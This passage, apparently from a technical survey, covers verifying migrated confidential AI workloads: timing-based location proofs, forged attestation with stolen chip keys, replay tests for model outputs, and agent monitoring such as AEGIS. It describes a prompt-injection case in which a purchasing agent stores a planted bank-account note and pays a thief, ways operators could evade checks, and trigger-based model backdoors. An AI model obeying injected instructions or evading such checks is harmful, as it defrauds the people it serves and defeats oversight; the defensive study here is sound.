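The choice of column can determine whether a measurement confirms the country. A circle with a 100 km radius around Frankfurt lies entirely within Germany, but one with a 150 km radius reaches into France. The smaller circle is valid only if the signal travels through ordinary fibre, but radio links are faster, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. A verifier who suspects the operator should therefore use the larger circle.

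Machines usually appear farther away than they are in delay measurements, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment takes time to forward messages. Rezabek and colleagues prefer TPM evidence partly because this noise makes delay measurements inaccurate. However, the error can't make a machine seem closer than it is. An operator can add distance by holding back an answer, but the machine can't answer a random challenge before receiving it. A short delay is therefore good evidence that something nearby answered, though very little can be concluded from a long one.

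Comparing delays over time is a poor way to detect a migration, because an operator can hide the change with artificial delay. Dublin is about 1,090 km from Frankfurt, so moving a workload from Frankfurt to Dublin adds at least 7 milliseconds to the round trip to a verifier in Frankfurt, or 11 through fibre. An operator who planned the move could add 11 milliseconds to every answer for months beforehand, then remove the extra delay on the day of the move, and the readings would stay the same. The verifier should instead set a fixed limit, such as 1 millisecond, and treat any slower answer as a failure to prove the location.

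Several verifiers can each draw a circle that contains the machine, so the machine has to be where all the circles overlap. This works only if the verifiers' equipment is at its recorded location. Krishnan and colleagues name displaced anchors and relays as the weaknesses of such methods.

A nearby machine can also answer for a distant one if it has a copy of the distant machine's key, or if the protocol accepts an answer from any machine. To rule out the second case, the answer must depend on a secret that exists only inside the workload's TEE. Attestation evidence would do this, but it takes too long to produce. A hardware TPM's quote takes about 0.55 seconds, so the response time could only show that the machine is within 82,500 km, more than twice the Earth's circumference. Even the 3.4-millisecond processor report that Gu, Chen and colleagues measured would add 510 km to the distance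 limit.

A practical protocol would separate attestation from timing. The VM would first create a key inside its TEE and have the processor attest it, with no time limit. The verifier would then time short answers that the VM computes with that key. A keyed hash of a short message takes on the order of a microsecond, which adds only about 150 metres to the distance limit.

### Attestation keys stolen from server processors

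All of this evidence depends on keys inside chips, and since 2025 several research teams have shown that people with physical access to a server can extract such keys. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attached a device to the memory connection of recent Intel and AMD servers and observed the encrypted traffic. They used this traffic to recover an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine that Intel's own checks classed as trustworthy. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

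With that key, they could sign attestation reports for programs running without protection. They also presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Omega's method of putting a hash of the GPU report in the CPU report would not have stopped them, because they could forge the CPU report. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential VM.

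Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, groups this work with two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which affected an older generation of Intel servers. Intel says its products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a microcode update can't fix the memory encryption, and they therefore expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

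An attacker who steals a processor's signing key can use it anywhere, so its signatures no longer prove where a workload is running. DCEA's proof assumes that nobody can forge these signatures. With a stolen key, an attacker could sign a false processor report that names the key of a genuine vTPM in the cloud. Both halves of the evidence would then pass verification, even if the hospital's data went to a garage. The attacker could also certify a false timing key and put it on a machine next to the verifier, and that machine would answer within a millisecond.

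However, the thief can't hide which chip the key came from, because the processor maker's certificate ties the key to that chip's ID. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses this to detect the fraud. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for the ID of every processor it manages. The verifier performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the chip ID in the evidence matches one of these certificates. A key stolen from a processor that the organisation doesn't manage fails this check. In Sakurai's tests on Intel TDX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

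Intel and AMD have comparable schemes, each of which works only with the company's own processors. Intel's lets a machine's owner sign the machine's ID, and AMD's gives a cloud provider a signing key that marks reports as coming from the provider's machines. Chuang and colleagues describe protecting TEE deployments by checking that a machine is in a secure cloud or, more restrictively, that its processor is on a list of processors in known secure locations.

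Such a list fails if somebody extracts a key from a listed processor, for instance before the organisation buys the machine or during a visit to the data centre. Sakurai leaves these risks to the organisation's guards and purchasing department. Guards aren't always enough, because Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors.

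The certificates also identify an organisation rather than a building. A provider with data centres in ten countries might sign for all of them with the same key. If it ships a server from Germany to Ireland, the server's certificate stays valid until somebody revokes it.

### What the location of a chip leaves open

Even if the hospital has convincing evidence that a particular GPU is in Frankfurt, that GPU could be working for another customer while the hospital's model runs on a different GPU in Dublin. To show that the model is in Frankfurt, the verifier also needs evidence of the kind that Omega collects, which ties the GPU to the hospital's VM and the VM to the approved weights.

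The geofencing draft has a similar gap. It locates a host and its identity agent, but Krishnan and colleagues explicitly leave the connection between an individual workload and that agent to other documents. With DCEA, the connection relies on the processor's report, which covers the VM but not the GPU.

The location of a chip is also weak evidence of where the data is. A model server in Frankfurt can write its logs to a disk in another country, send backups there, or pass patients' questions to an outside tool. Administrators may also connect to it from abroad. India's rule on payment data governs where companies store the data, so locating a processor wouldn't establish compliance.

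Evidence that the workload is running in Frankfurt also does not rule out a second copy elsewhere. The operator could have left one running in Dublin, so the hospital still needs the controls that leave only one copy active.

### Renewing the evidence after a move

Location evidence goes out of date as soon as a live-migrated workload resumes elsewhere. As part of the admission checks, the operator should therefore obtain location evidence for the destination before sending any memory. The verifier should then request new evidence as soon as the workload resumes.

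With DCEA, the verifier should require a signature from the current host's TPM that covers a new nonce. If the design works as intended, the vTPM's attestation key can't leave the source, so the destination has to create a new key and have its own TPM sign it. But if the vTPM's keys move with the VM, as they commonly do, the source TPM's signature still matches the key, and a verifier that had stored that signature would conclude that the VM was still in Frankfurt.

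Krishnan and colleagues recommend a new round of attestation whenever a host moves between zones. They allow the verifier to keep the earlier evidence of integrity while it reassesses the location. That makes sense for a laptop or an edge device, which is the same machine after it moves. In a live migration, the workload moves to a different machine, so the verifier needs new evidence of both integrity and location. Since the VM may not detect the move, the safest arrangement is to renew its short-lived credentials only in return for current evidence of both.

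The draft lists inventory changes and failed location checks as reasons for a full new check, in addition to the restarts and firmware changes that cancel any attestation result. Restarts matter for location because moving a server to another building normally means unplugging it, and a TPM counts its resets. If the count hasn't changed since the last full check, the machine has probably stayed where it was. The draft also permits longer-lasting results for sites with unreliable connections, but the hospital shouldn't accept those for a workload that can move to another country in seconds.

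Checks at regular times are easy to evade, as the back-and-forth attack on SEV-SNP showed, so the verifier should choose the times at random. If the operator moves the workload abroad for one hour in a day, the probability that k independent random checks all miss it is

$$\left(\frac{23}{24}\right)^k$$

With 24 checks a day, the operator escapes detection 36% of the time. With 240 checks, the chance falls to about 1 in 27,000. At 0.6 seconds each, those 240 checks would take under two and a half minutes.

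The verifier also has to set a deadline for each answer, or the operator could bring the workload back after receiving the challenge. Pre-copy takes about 14 seconds to move the example's 160 GB server, so a 5-second deadline would prevent this. Five seconds would be too long for a small agent, or for a VM that moves by post-copy and resumes almost immediately. A timed challenge with a 1-millisecond limit leaves no time to bring back either one.

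## Testing whether the resumed model gives the same outputs

A server in the right building can still give different outputs from the one the hospital approved. Matching weight-file hashes don't rule this out, because they don't cover the KV cache, the sampling settings or the kernels that do the arithmetic. In their study of persistent agents, Zhao and Zhao also left the comparison of outputs to separate tests.

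The obvious test is to ask the model the same questions before and after the move and compare the answers, but even an unchanged model may answer differently the second time.

### Why identical weights can give different text

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, so small discrepancies are common.

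Small numerical differences matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers even though the temperature was 0, meaning it always picked the most probable token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After a split like this, each answer continues from a different text, so the two may differ more as they go on.

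The same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because batch sizes vary. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels split up long sums differently for small and large batches. The hospital could therefore get different answers to one prompt at noon and at 3 a.m., without any migration. People often attribute these differences to a GPU's parallel cores finishing in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this isn't the main cause, because a GPU that processes the same batch twice normally gives identical results.

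A move can add other differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs also changes a model's answers, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought. New serving software may use new kernels. At temperatures above 0, a different random seed changes the text even if all the arithmetic matches. CRIUgpu's restore doesn't prevent the output from changing, because it doesn't control later batches.

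Batch-invariant kernels remove the largest cause of differing outputs by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. The standard vLLM server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into optimising the kernels.

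LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work with a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels require new implementations and impose a fixed overhead on the whole workload, no matter how little of it needs determinism.

If the source and destination have the same GPUs, software and batch-invariant kernels, the test is simple: any difference in output indicates a fault. These kernels don't guarantee identical outputs across different hardware or software versions. Using them only during the test would avoid slowing normal service, but the test would then miss faults in the kernels that serve the hospital's users. Most operators will need a test that tolerates small differences.

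### A replay test for a migrated server

The hospital's auditor could test the model server like this:

1. **Record.** Before the move, the source answers a few hundred test prompts. The auditor saves each prompt with its settings and seed, the exact tokens of the answer, and the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each position.
2. **Calibrate.** A second trusted host, with the same hardware and software as the destination, answers the same prompts. The differences between the two honest hosts set the tolerance.
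3. **Replay.** After the move, the auditor sends the prompts and seeds to the destination, mixed with ordinary traffic so that the host can't easily recognise them.
4. **Score.** A trusted reference server with the approved weights reads the destination's answers and computes how far each token departs from its own choice.
5. **Continue.** The destination continues several conversations that began on the source, once from the transferred KV cache and once from an empty cache that it refills from the tokens.

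Scoring each token works better than comparing finished texts, because one harmless difference would make the rest of the texts differ. The reference server takes the destination's tokens as given and checks each one separately. It can also process a whole answer at once instead of generating it token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times.

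The destination must not do the scoring, since a dishonest host could report a perfect result. An auditor without a reference server can compare the destination's answers with the saved tokens and probabilities, but only up to the first token that differs.

A test that starts from an empty cache does not check the transferred cache. If the model passes that test but fails when it continues from the transferred cache, the cache is probably damaged, outdated or from another conversation. If it fails both tests, the weights, settings or software are more likely to be at fault. The transferred cache can also hide degraded weights at the destination, because it still holds the source's accurate values for all the earlier tokens, so a short continuation might look nearly normal.

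The two continuations need separate tolerances, because even software that hasn't been tampered with may process cached and new tokens in different pieces. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a conversation has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs five blocks, but the same 128 tokens without a cache fit into four, so the sums run in a different order.

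If each of 300 answers has 300 tokens, the destination has to generate 90,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second for each of 64 simultaneous requests, this takes about 28 seconds. An operator who drains and reloads the server can run most of the test before handing over any conversations. After a true live migration, the server is already answering users while the test runs.

### Scoring tokens with a shared seed

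Karvonen and colleagues developed a score for step 4, called Token-DiFR. Most modern serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's logit, the model's raw score for that token, and taking the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here ℓ is the logit, T the temperature and g the noise, which the seed determines. Two servers with the same seed use the same noise, so only their logits can differ. The score is the gap between the reference server's preferred token and the token that the destination chose:

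$$\delta = z_{\text{preferred}} - z_{\text{chosen}}$$

Suppose the reference server computes a total of 10.51 for "Queens" and 10.50 for "New". If the destination chose "New", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If it chose a token with a total of 7.50, the gap is 3.01, which is much more suspicious. The method caps extreme gaps and averages the scores over many tokens.

Counting matching tokens would be a weaker test than measuring the size of the gaps. Honest servers matched on over 98% of tokens, but servers with minor faults often matched on over 95%.

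Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, using a tolerance that allowed for honest servers having different GPUs. A value of 0.5 means the method did no better than guessing, and 1 means it separated honest and altered servers perfectly. The values are based only on thresholds that raise false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches.

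| Change to the server | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights reduced from 16 to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache reduced to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method missed the temperature change because honest GPUs differed from each other by at least as much. When the reference server had the same GPU type, software and configuration as the server under test, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. The auditor should therefore calibrate on hardware that matches the destination instead of pooling results from every available machine.

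Calibration also requires deciding which hosts count as honest. For the same model, a nominally correct server running Hugging Face's software had an average gap of 0.06, while the server with 4-bit weights had 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face server out of their main baseline. An auditor who included it might have set the tolerance loose enough to pass a degraded model.

The comparison method also has to suit the fault. In one test, the server ignored the model's logits for 1% of tokens and picked at random between the top two candidates. The average gap didn't reveal this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a version that counted only the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

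In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services running Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, which requires no seed. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertises. The other three differed more from the reference, and two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. An auditor who gets a high divergence score after a migration should check the configuration before suspecting the weights.

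If the auditor tested only at temperature 0, a dishonest host could serve the approved model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. So the auditor needs to test at the hospital's normal settings, and the operator has to disclose how the server samples tokens and let the auditor set the seed. The reference server also needs the weights, so a customer can't use this method on a model whose owner keeps them secret. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

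### Comparing internal values or plain text

A server can also record some of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token. A fault can change these values slightly even when the chosen token stays the same, so checking them reveals the fault sooner. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) save the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens, in a 258-byte record. The verifier runs the approved model over the same text and compares the values. Large activations are useful for this comparison because rounding affects them less than it affects small ones.

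The comparison first counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale, and allows up to 38 mismatches. Honest servers with different GPUs and attention kernels had at most 28. Hidden instructions added to the prompt, even a short request to praise tacos, caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. The method also detected 16-bit arithmetic used in place of 32-bit.

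Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses. However, they chose the thresholds after analysing the errors of the same honest servers, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than the detection of altered prompts and other models, where the margins were wide. The margin for 8-bit arithmetic was small. They did not test compressed KV caches, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

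Activation-DiFR, a second method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection that both sides derive from a shared seed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needed about 4 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and 16 to 20 to detect an 8-bit KV cache. It used 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Neither method stops a dishonest host from writing the answer with a small model, then running the approved model over the finished text to produce valid activations. The record shows that the approved model can process the text, but not that it wrote the text. A shared seed addresses this by leaving the host very few acceptable tokens at each step.

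Customers who have neither the seed nor the activations can compare samples of text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted model and the service under test. The test measures whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source, for instance by counting the positions where the tokens differ. To set the threshold, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers' source labels and recalculates the difference.

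Comparing output text is easy but misses subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on smaller models with reduced precision and answers of up to 50 tokens. The test detected the change less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. It could also give false results, because honest services running the same model sometimes differed considerably. For a migration, text comparison is mainly useful for detecting a badly wrong model or configuration.

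### Checking the GPU's arithmetic during use

Replay tests check a sample of answers, often after users have received them. Another method checks the GPU's results before the model uses them. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, VeriAttn, in which a confidential VM on Intel TDX verifies an untrusted GPU's attention calculation.

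Checking a matrix multiplication takes much less work than doing it. If the GPU claims that the product of matrices E and V is U, the VM multiplies both sides by a secret random vector w and tests whether

$$E(Vw) \approx Uw$$

For one attention head with a 6,000-token prompt and 128 numbers per token, the full product takes about 4.6 billion multiplications and the check about 38 million. The GPU has no access to w, so it can't compute errors that cancel out. A second check covers the exponentials in the attention calculation. Multiplying exponentials is the same as adding their exponents, so the VM can verify a whole row with one logarithm. Both checks accept discrepancies up to twice the largest one in honest runs.

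Chen and colleagues tested the two checks during prompt processing and text generation. In 1,000 trials of each combination, they changed some of the GPU's results by 1%, or by 0.01 for small values, and VeriAttn detected every change. It also accepted all 1,000 unaltered runs of each combination. Zero errors in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. The trials used random faults and did not test an attacker, who could keep each change within the tolerance.

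With a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times sooner than an older way of dividing the work between a TEE and a GPU, and was 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than running the whole model on the VM's own processor. Neither comparison measures how much slower it is than ordinary GPU serving.

Cryptographic proofs can verify the calculation without trusted hardware, but they are far slower. zkLLM, one such system, took about 100 times as long as VeriAttn. According to Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM needs 986 seconds to commit to the calculation and 803 seconds to prove it for each pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. An answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days for the commitment and 18 for the proof.

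VeriAttn protects correctness but not confidentiality, so the GPU can still expose patients' data. A GPU in confidential mode protects both, if the customer trusts its manufacturer. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that this mode reduced an H100's throughput by only 4% to 8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs. The hospital would do better with a confidential GPU where one is available.

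VeriAttn could help with migration where no confidential GPU is available. During text generation, the VM keeps the complete KV cache in its encrypted memory, which Intel's procedure could move with the rest of the VM. The destination's GPU would then start with data from the VM, and the VM would keep checking the GPU's results. Chen and colleagues did not test a migration.

### How many prompts to test

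Reduced precision affects almost every answer, so a few prompts will usually reveal it. Other changes show up rarely. If a change shows on a share p of prompts, the probability that n independent test prompts reveal it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a change alters the output on 1% of prompts (p = 0.01), a test of 300 prompts has a 95% chance of detecting it. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p prompts, so a change that shows on one prompt in 1,000 requires about 3,000. The test prompts have to resemble the hospital's real requests, or the change may show up much less often in the test than in use.

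This calculation assumes that the test never raises a false alarm. Suppose an honest host exceeds the tolerance on 0.1% of prompts. Over 300 prompts, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.999^{300} \approx 26\%$$

An auditor who rejected a host after a single alarm would therefore reject about a quarter of honest hosts. Requiring more alarms reduces this risk but also makes the test miss more real changes. The table assumes a change that shows on 1% of prompts, with false alarms continuing at the same rate:

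| Alarms needed to reject | Prompts | Honest hosts rejected | Changed hosts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 26% | 96% |
| 2 | 300 | 3.7% | 84% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.4% | 64% |
| 3 | 600 | 2.3% | 96% |

Doubling the number of prompts and requiring three alarms keeps the detection rate at 96% and rejects far fewer honest hosts. The auditor could instead repeat each failed prompt with a new seed and reject the host only if that prompt fails again. If false alarms are independent, an honest host would fail the same prompt twice in only about 0.03% of 300-prompt tests. False alarms may not be independent, because a prompt that leads to several near-ties could fail repeatedly on an honest host.

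None of these rules helps against a change that appears only on a secret trigger. Suppose someone alters the model so that it misbehaves only when a prompt contains three particular words in a particular order. If each word comes from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion combinations. A tester who tried random combinations at 1,000 prompts per second would need about 95 years for a 95% chance of finding the right one. Ordinary test prompts would almost never contain the trigger, so p is close to zero and the altered model would pass.

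Comparing the hash of the weights would detect this alteration if it was present when the destination loaded them. If the change was made later in GPU memory, the auditor could replay real conversations instead of test prompts. An attacker who uses the trigger leaves the altered answer in the record. But if the attacker uses the trigger only once, a random audit of 1% of conversations has a 1% chance of including that answer. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 95% of conversations.

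## What a passed check leaves unknown about the computation

Suppose the hospital's workload passes every check after a migration. The host is approved and in Frankfurt, the hashes match, no second copy is running, and the test answers are within tolerance. The auditor knows which program is running, where it is running, and what state it resumed from, but not what it will do next.

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) traces this gap to the design of remote attestation, which certifies only which executable is running. Customers who want assurance that the program will follow some policy therefore have to trust the vendor's claims about that executable.

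Attesting the code is often enough for simple programs. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that it effectively attests the behaviour too if the code is fixed and its path is fully specified in advance. AI agents don't meet this condition. What an agent does also depends on the requests it receives, the notes it has saved, the documents it reads and the tools it loads later, and a measurement taken at launch covers none of these.

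### A malicious instruction that moves intact

Suppose that in March the hospital's purchasing agent reads a document with a hidden line of text. The line claims that a regular supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number, which belongs to a thief. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data an AI system will read. The agent saves the claim as a note in its long-term memory. Nothing happens at first, because no invoice from that supplier is due.

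In May, the operator moves the agent from host A to host B, and the verifier runs its checks:

| Check | Result | Why it doesn't reveal the note |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of host B | pass | it covers the host's hardware and software |
| Hashes of the code, model and fixed prompts | pass | nobody has changed them |
| Authentication code on the saved state | pass | the note is a genuine part of that state |
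| Counter and fencing epoch | pass | the save is the latest one, and only one copy is active |
| TALOS's trace of system calls | pass | the agent reloads its memory in the usual way |
| Output test | pass | no test prompt mentions this supplier |

When an invoice from the supplier arrives the next day, the agent finds its note and sends €12,000 to the thief, using a valid credential and a correctly stored idempotency key. The migration worked correctly and preserved the note, without which the authentication code would not have matched.

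Recovery is also awkward. The operator could restore a save from before March, but rollback protection is designed to reject old saves. If the operator overrides it, the agent also loses its record of two months of payments and may repeat them. Deleting only the note would be better, but somebody would first have to find it.

### Other limits of the evidence

Launch evidence goes out of date as a VM loads more software. Thijsman and colleagues designed 2cVM to attest future behaviour as well. The parties agree on a manifest that lists the software components, the data each may read and the outputs each may produce. Trusted software in the VM enforces the manifest, which nobody can change while the VM runs.

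Thijsman and colleagues call this enforcement syntactic because it restricts where data can go but doesn't inspect the content. Even if a manifest allowed the purchasing agent to contact only the hospital's bank, the order to pay the thief would still reach the bank.

An approved program may also have bugs. The Intel TDX module that let a host switch on debugging was a genuine, current release, so its measurement was correct. Kurtz and Krawiecka observe that a signature on code is worth only as much as the signer's evaluation of it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a way to attach such an evaluation to secret code. A language model inside a TEE inspects the code for known vulnerabilities and backdoors, and the TEE signs the score together with the code's hash. A customer can then match the hash in later evidence to the audit without seeing the code. The customer still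 has to decide how much to trust the audit, since a language model can miss problems.

The hash of a model's weights identifies the file but doesn't describe what the model learned in training. If the approved model already had a secret trigger when the owner signed the manifest, an unchanged copy would have the same trigger and still pass the check. An auditor has to study the model itself to learn how it behaves.

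Attestation of one VM also provides no information about other workloads on the same hardware. The operator could start a second VM next to the hospital's and run any program in it, and the hospital's attestation report would not change. Evidence that one VM holds all of a server's GPUs would limit what other VMs on that server could run, but the verifier would need to know how many GPUs the server has, and the operator may own other servers.

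### What Rice's theorem rules out

A general tool that reads a program and predicts whether it will misbehave would fill much of this gap. Rice's theorem, proved by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in the early 1950s, shows that no such tool can always be right. Write φ_p for the function that program p computes, and let S be a set containing some of the functions that programs can compute, but not all of them. Then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program p, whether

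$$\varphi_p \in S$$

Here S is a property of behaviour, such as never paying an account missing from the supplier list. It is non-trivial because some programs have it and others don't.

No checker can decide for every program whether it will ever pay an unlisted account. If one could, it could also be used to decide whether any program P finishes. We would write a program Q that simulates P with its payments blocked and then, if P finishes, pays an unlisted account. Q would do so only if P finishes, so running the checker on Q would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program.

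The theorem is narrower than people sometimes assume, and leaves several things possible:

- **Proving one program correct.** A short payment program that looks up every account number before paying can have a proof that it never pays an unlisted one. The theorem excludes only a method that works for all programs.
- **Rejecting whatever is unclear.** A checker can accept only programs it can prove safe, if its users don't mind that it also turns away some safe ones.
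- **Monitoring one run.** A gateway that checks each payment order against the list before forwarding it doesn't have to predict anything.

The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, so it doesn't rule out exhaustively testing a language model on its own. A model with fixed weights and a limit on prompt length has a finite number of possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

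### Attempts to attest more than code

Haldar and colleagues proposed semantic attestation, in which a trusted component reports on a program's properties instead of its hash. For this component they used a language virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java programs, which is different from the virtual machines that operators migrate. It executes portable code one instruction at a time or translates it for the processor, so it can analyse a program beforehand and monitor it as it runs. The verifier sends the checks to perform, and the language virtual machine carries them out and signs the results.

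The prototype monitored a file-sharing program. It captured the program's outgoing messages and checked that a message announcing a computer gave that computer's real address, and that a file offered in a reply existed. Without these checks, an attacker can fake such messages to direct a flood of traffic at a victim. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checks.

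In a second application, which used volunteers' computers to search for large prime numbers, the verifier sent each computer programs that tested its speed and the accuracy of its arithmetic before it received any work. In both applications, somebody had to choose in advance which property to check. The trusted machine itself also had to prove its identity with an ordinary hash. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so their chain of certificates started with the operating system.

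An attacker who exploits a memory bug can make unaltered code run in an order its programmer never intended, and a hash of the code won't show this. Control-flow attestation instead records the path a program takes through its code. *C-FLAT* (2016) describes a system for small embedded devices that combines the sequence of executed instructions, including branches and returns, into a fingerprint. An analysis tool works out the valid paths, and the verifier checks the fingerprint against them. The test program, which controlled a syringe pump, follows far fewer paths than a model server.

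Proof of execution links a piece of code to a particular output. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) presents a design, later called APEX, that adds a one-bit hardware flag to a small device. The device signs the code, its output and the flag together. No software can set the flag, and the hardware clears it if anything else changes the program's data during the run, or if the code or output changes before the device signs them. According to *Tiny-CFA* (2020), APEX does not protect against control-flow attacks by default, so the code might still have run in the wrong order.

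Cryptography can provide a similar proof without special hardware. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), an agent's operator publishes a commitment C to the agent's program P and then proves that

$$P(x_{\text{public}}, x_{\text{private}}) = y \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Commit}(P) = C$$

where y is the output. The verifier learns that this program produced this output without seeing the private inputs. An altered program has a different commitment, so the proof fails. The private inputs could include the purchasing agent's memory, though, and then the proof would be valid with the thief's note in it.

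The methods differ in what they would reveal about the thief's payment:

| Method | What the verifier learns | The payment to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic attestation | results of the checks it asked for | visible if somebody asked for a check on account numbers |
| Control-flow attestation | the path through the code | normal, because paying an invoice is a valid path |
| Proof of execution | that certain code produced a certain output | valid, because the agent really did issue the order |

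Control-flow attestation is poorly suited to detecting harmful instructions in a language model's text, because the model runs largely the same sequence of calculations whatever the text means. A harmful instruction changes the numbers in those calculations but hardly affects which calculations run.

### AEGIS and the actions of an authorised agent

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, a system that attests an agent's actions instead of its code. It is for agents on supercomputers that many research groups share. Their concern is a hijacked agent that has valid credentials and permission to read its user's files, but follows an attacker's instructions. The site has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to its language model, and the agent can leak data through it.

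AEGIS considers an attacker who can plant instructions in shared files, temporary folders or compromised tools, and who can hijack several agents at once. It assumes that the attacker doesn't have administrator rights and hasn't compromised the job scheduler, the verifier or the language model's provider.

Each agent gets a profile of permitted behaviour, signed and tied to its job number. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. Profiles cover five areas:

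| Area | Examples of constraints |
|---|---|
| Data access | permitted folders, read-only folders, volume limits |
| Network | permitted addresses, limit on data sent |
| Tools | permitted and forbidden programs |
| Execution | limits on running time, memory and machines |
| Data flow | boundaries between projects and between agents |

A collector on each machine hooks into the operating system's kernel and records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to an address, sends data or starts a program. Every second, it sends a signed bundle of this evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing to a file that another reads shortly afterwards. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent, cut off its access to shared files, suspend the job, or end it and revoke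 its credentials.

Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each on a 256-core server, using a poisoned shared file, a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS detected all of them. The median delay was about half a second because the attacks began halfway through each one-second interval, and it rose to 5 seconds with a ten-second interval. At the one-second setting, the verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. Recording adds more overhead to programs that do little except open or read files, which took 24% and 28% longer in tests designed to show the worst case.

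The median amount of data that left before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes. That is tiny compared with a research dataset, but 50 bytes can hold a password or an encryption key.

In a separate, scripted set of tests, AEGIS again caught all four attacks, while three simpler defences caught two each and a fourth caught none. Without an optional layer that recognises known injection phrases, which is off by default, AEGIS caught three of the four. Removing any one of three other specialised checks also let one attack through, and a profile that only restricted file paths caught none. The 100% detection rate is weak evidence about attacks that nobody anticipated, because the tests used only four attacks, all staged by the team that built the system.

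AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows with 42 actions in total. If the actions were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action. Li and colleagues accept that false alarms are possible.

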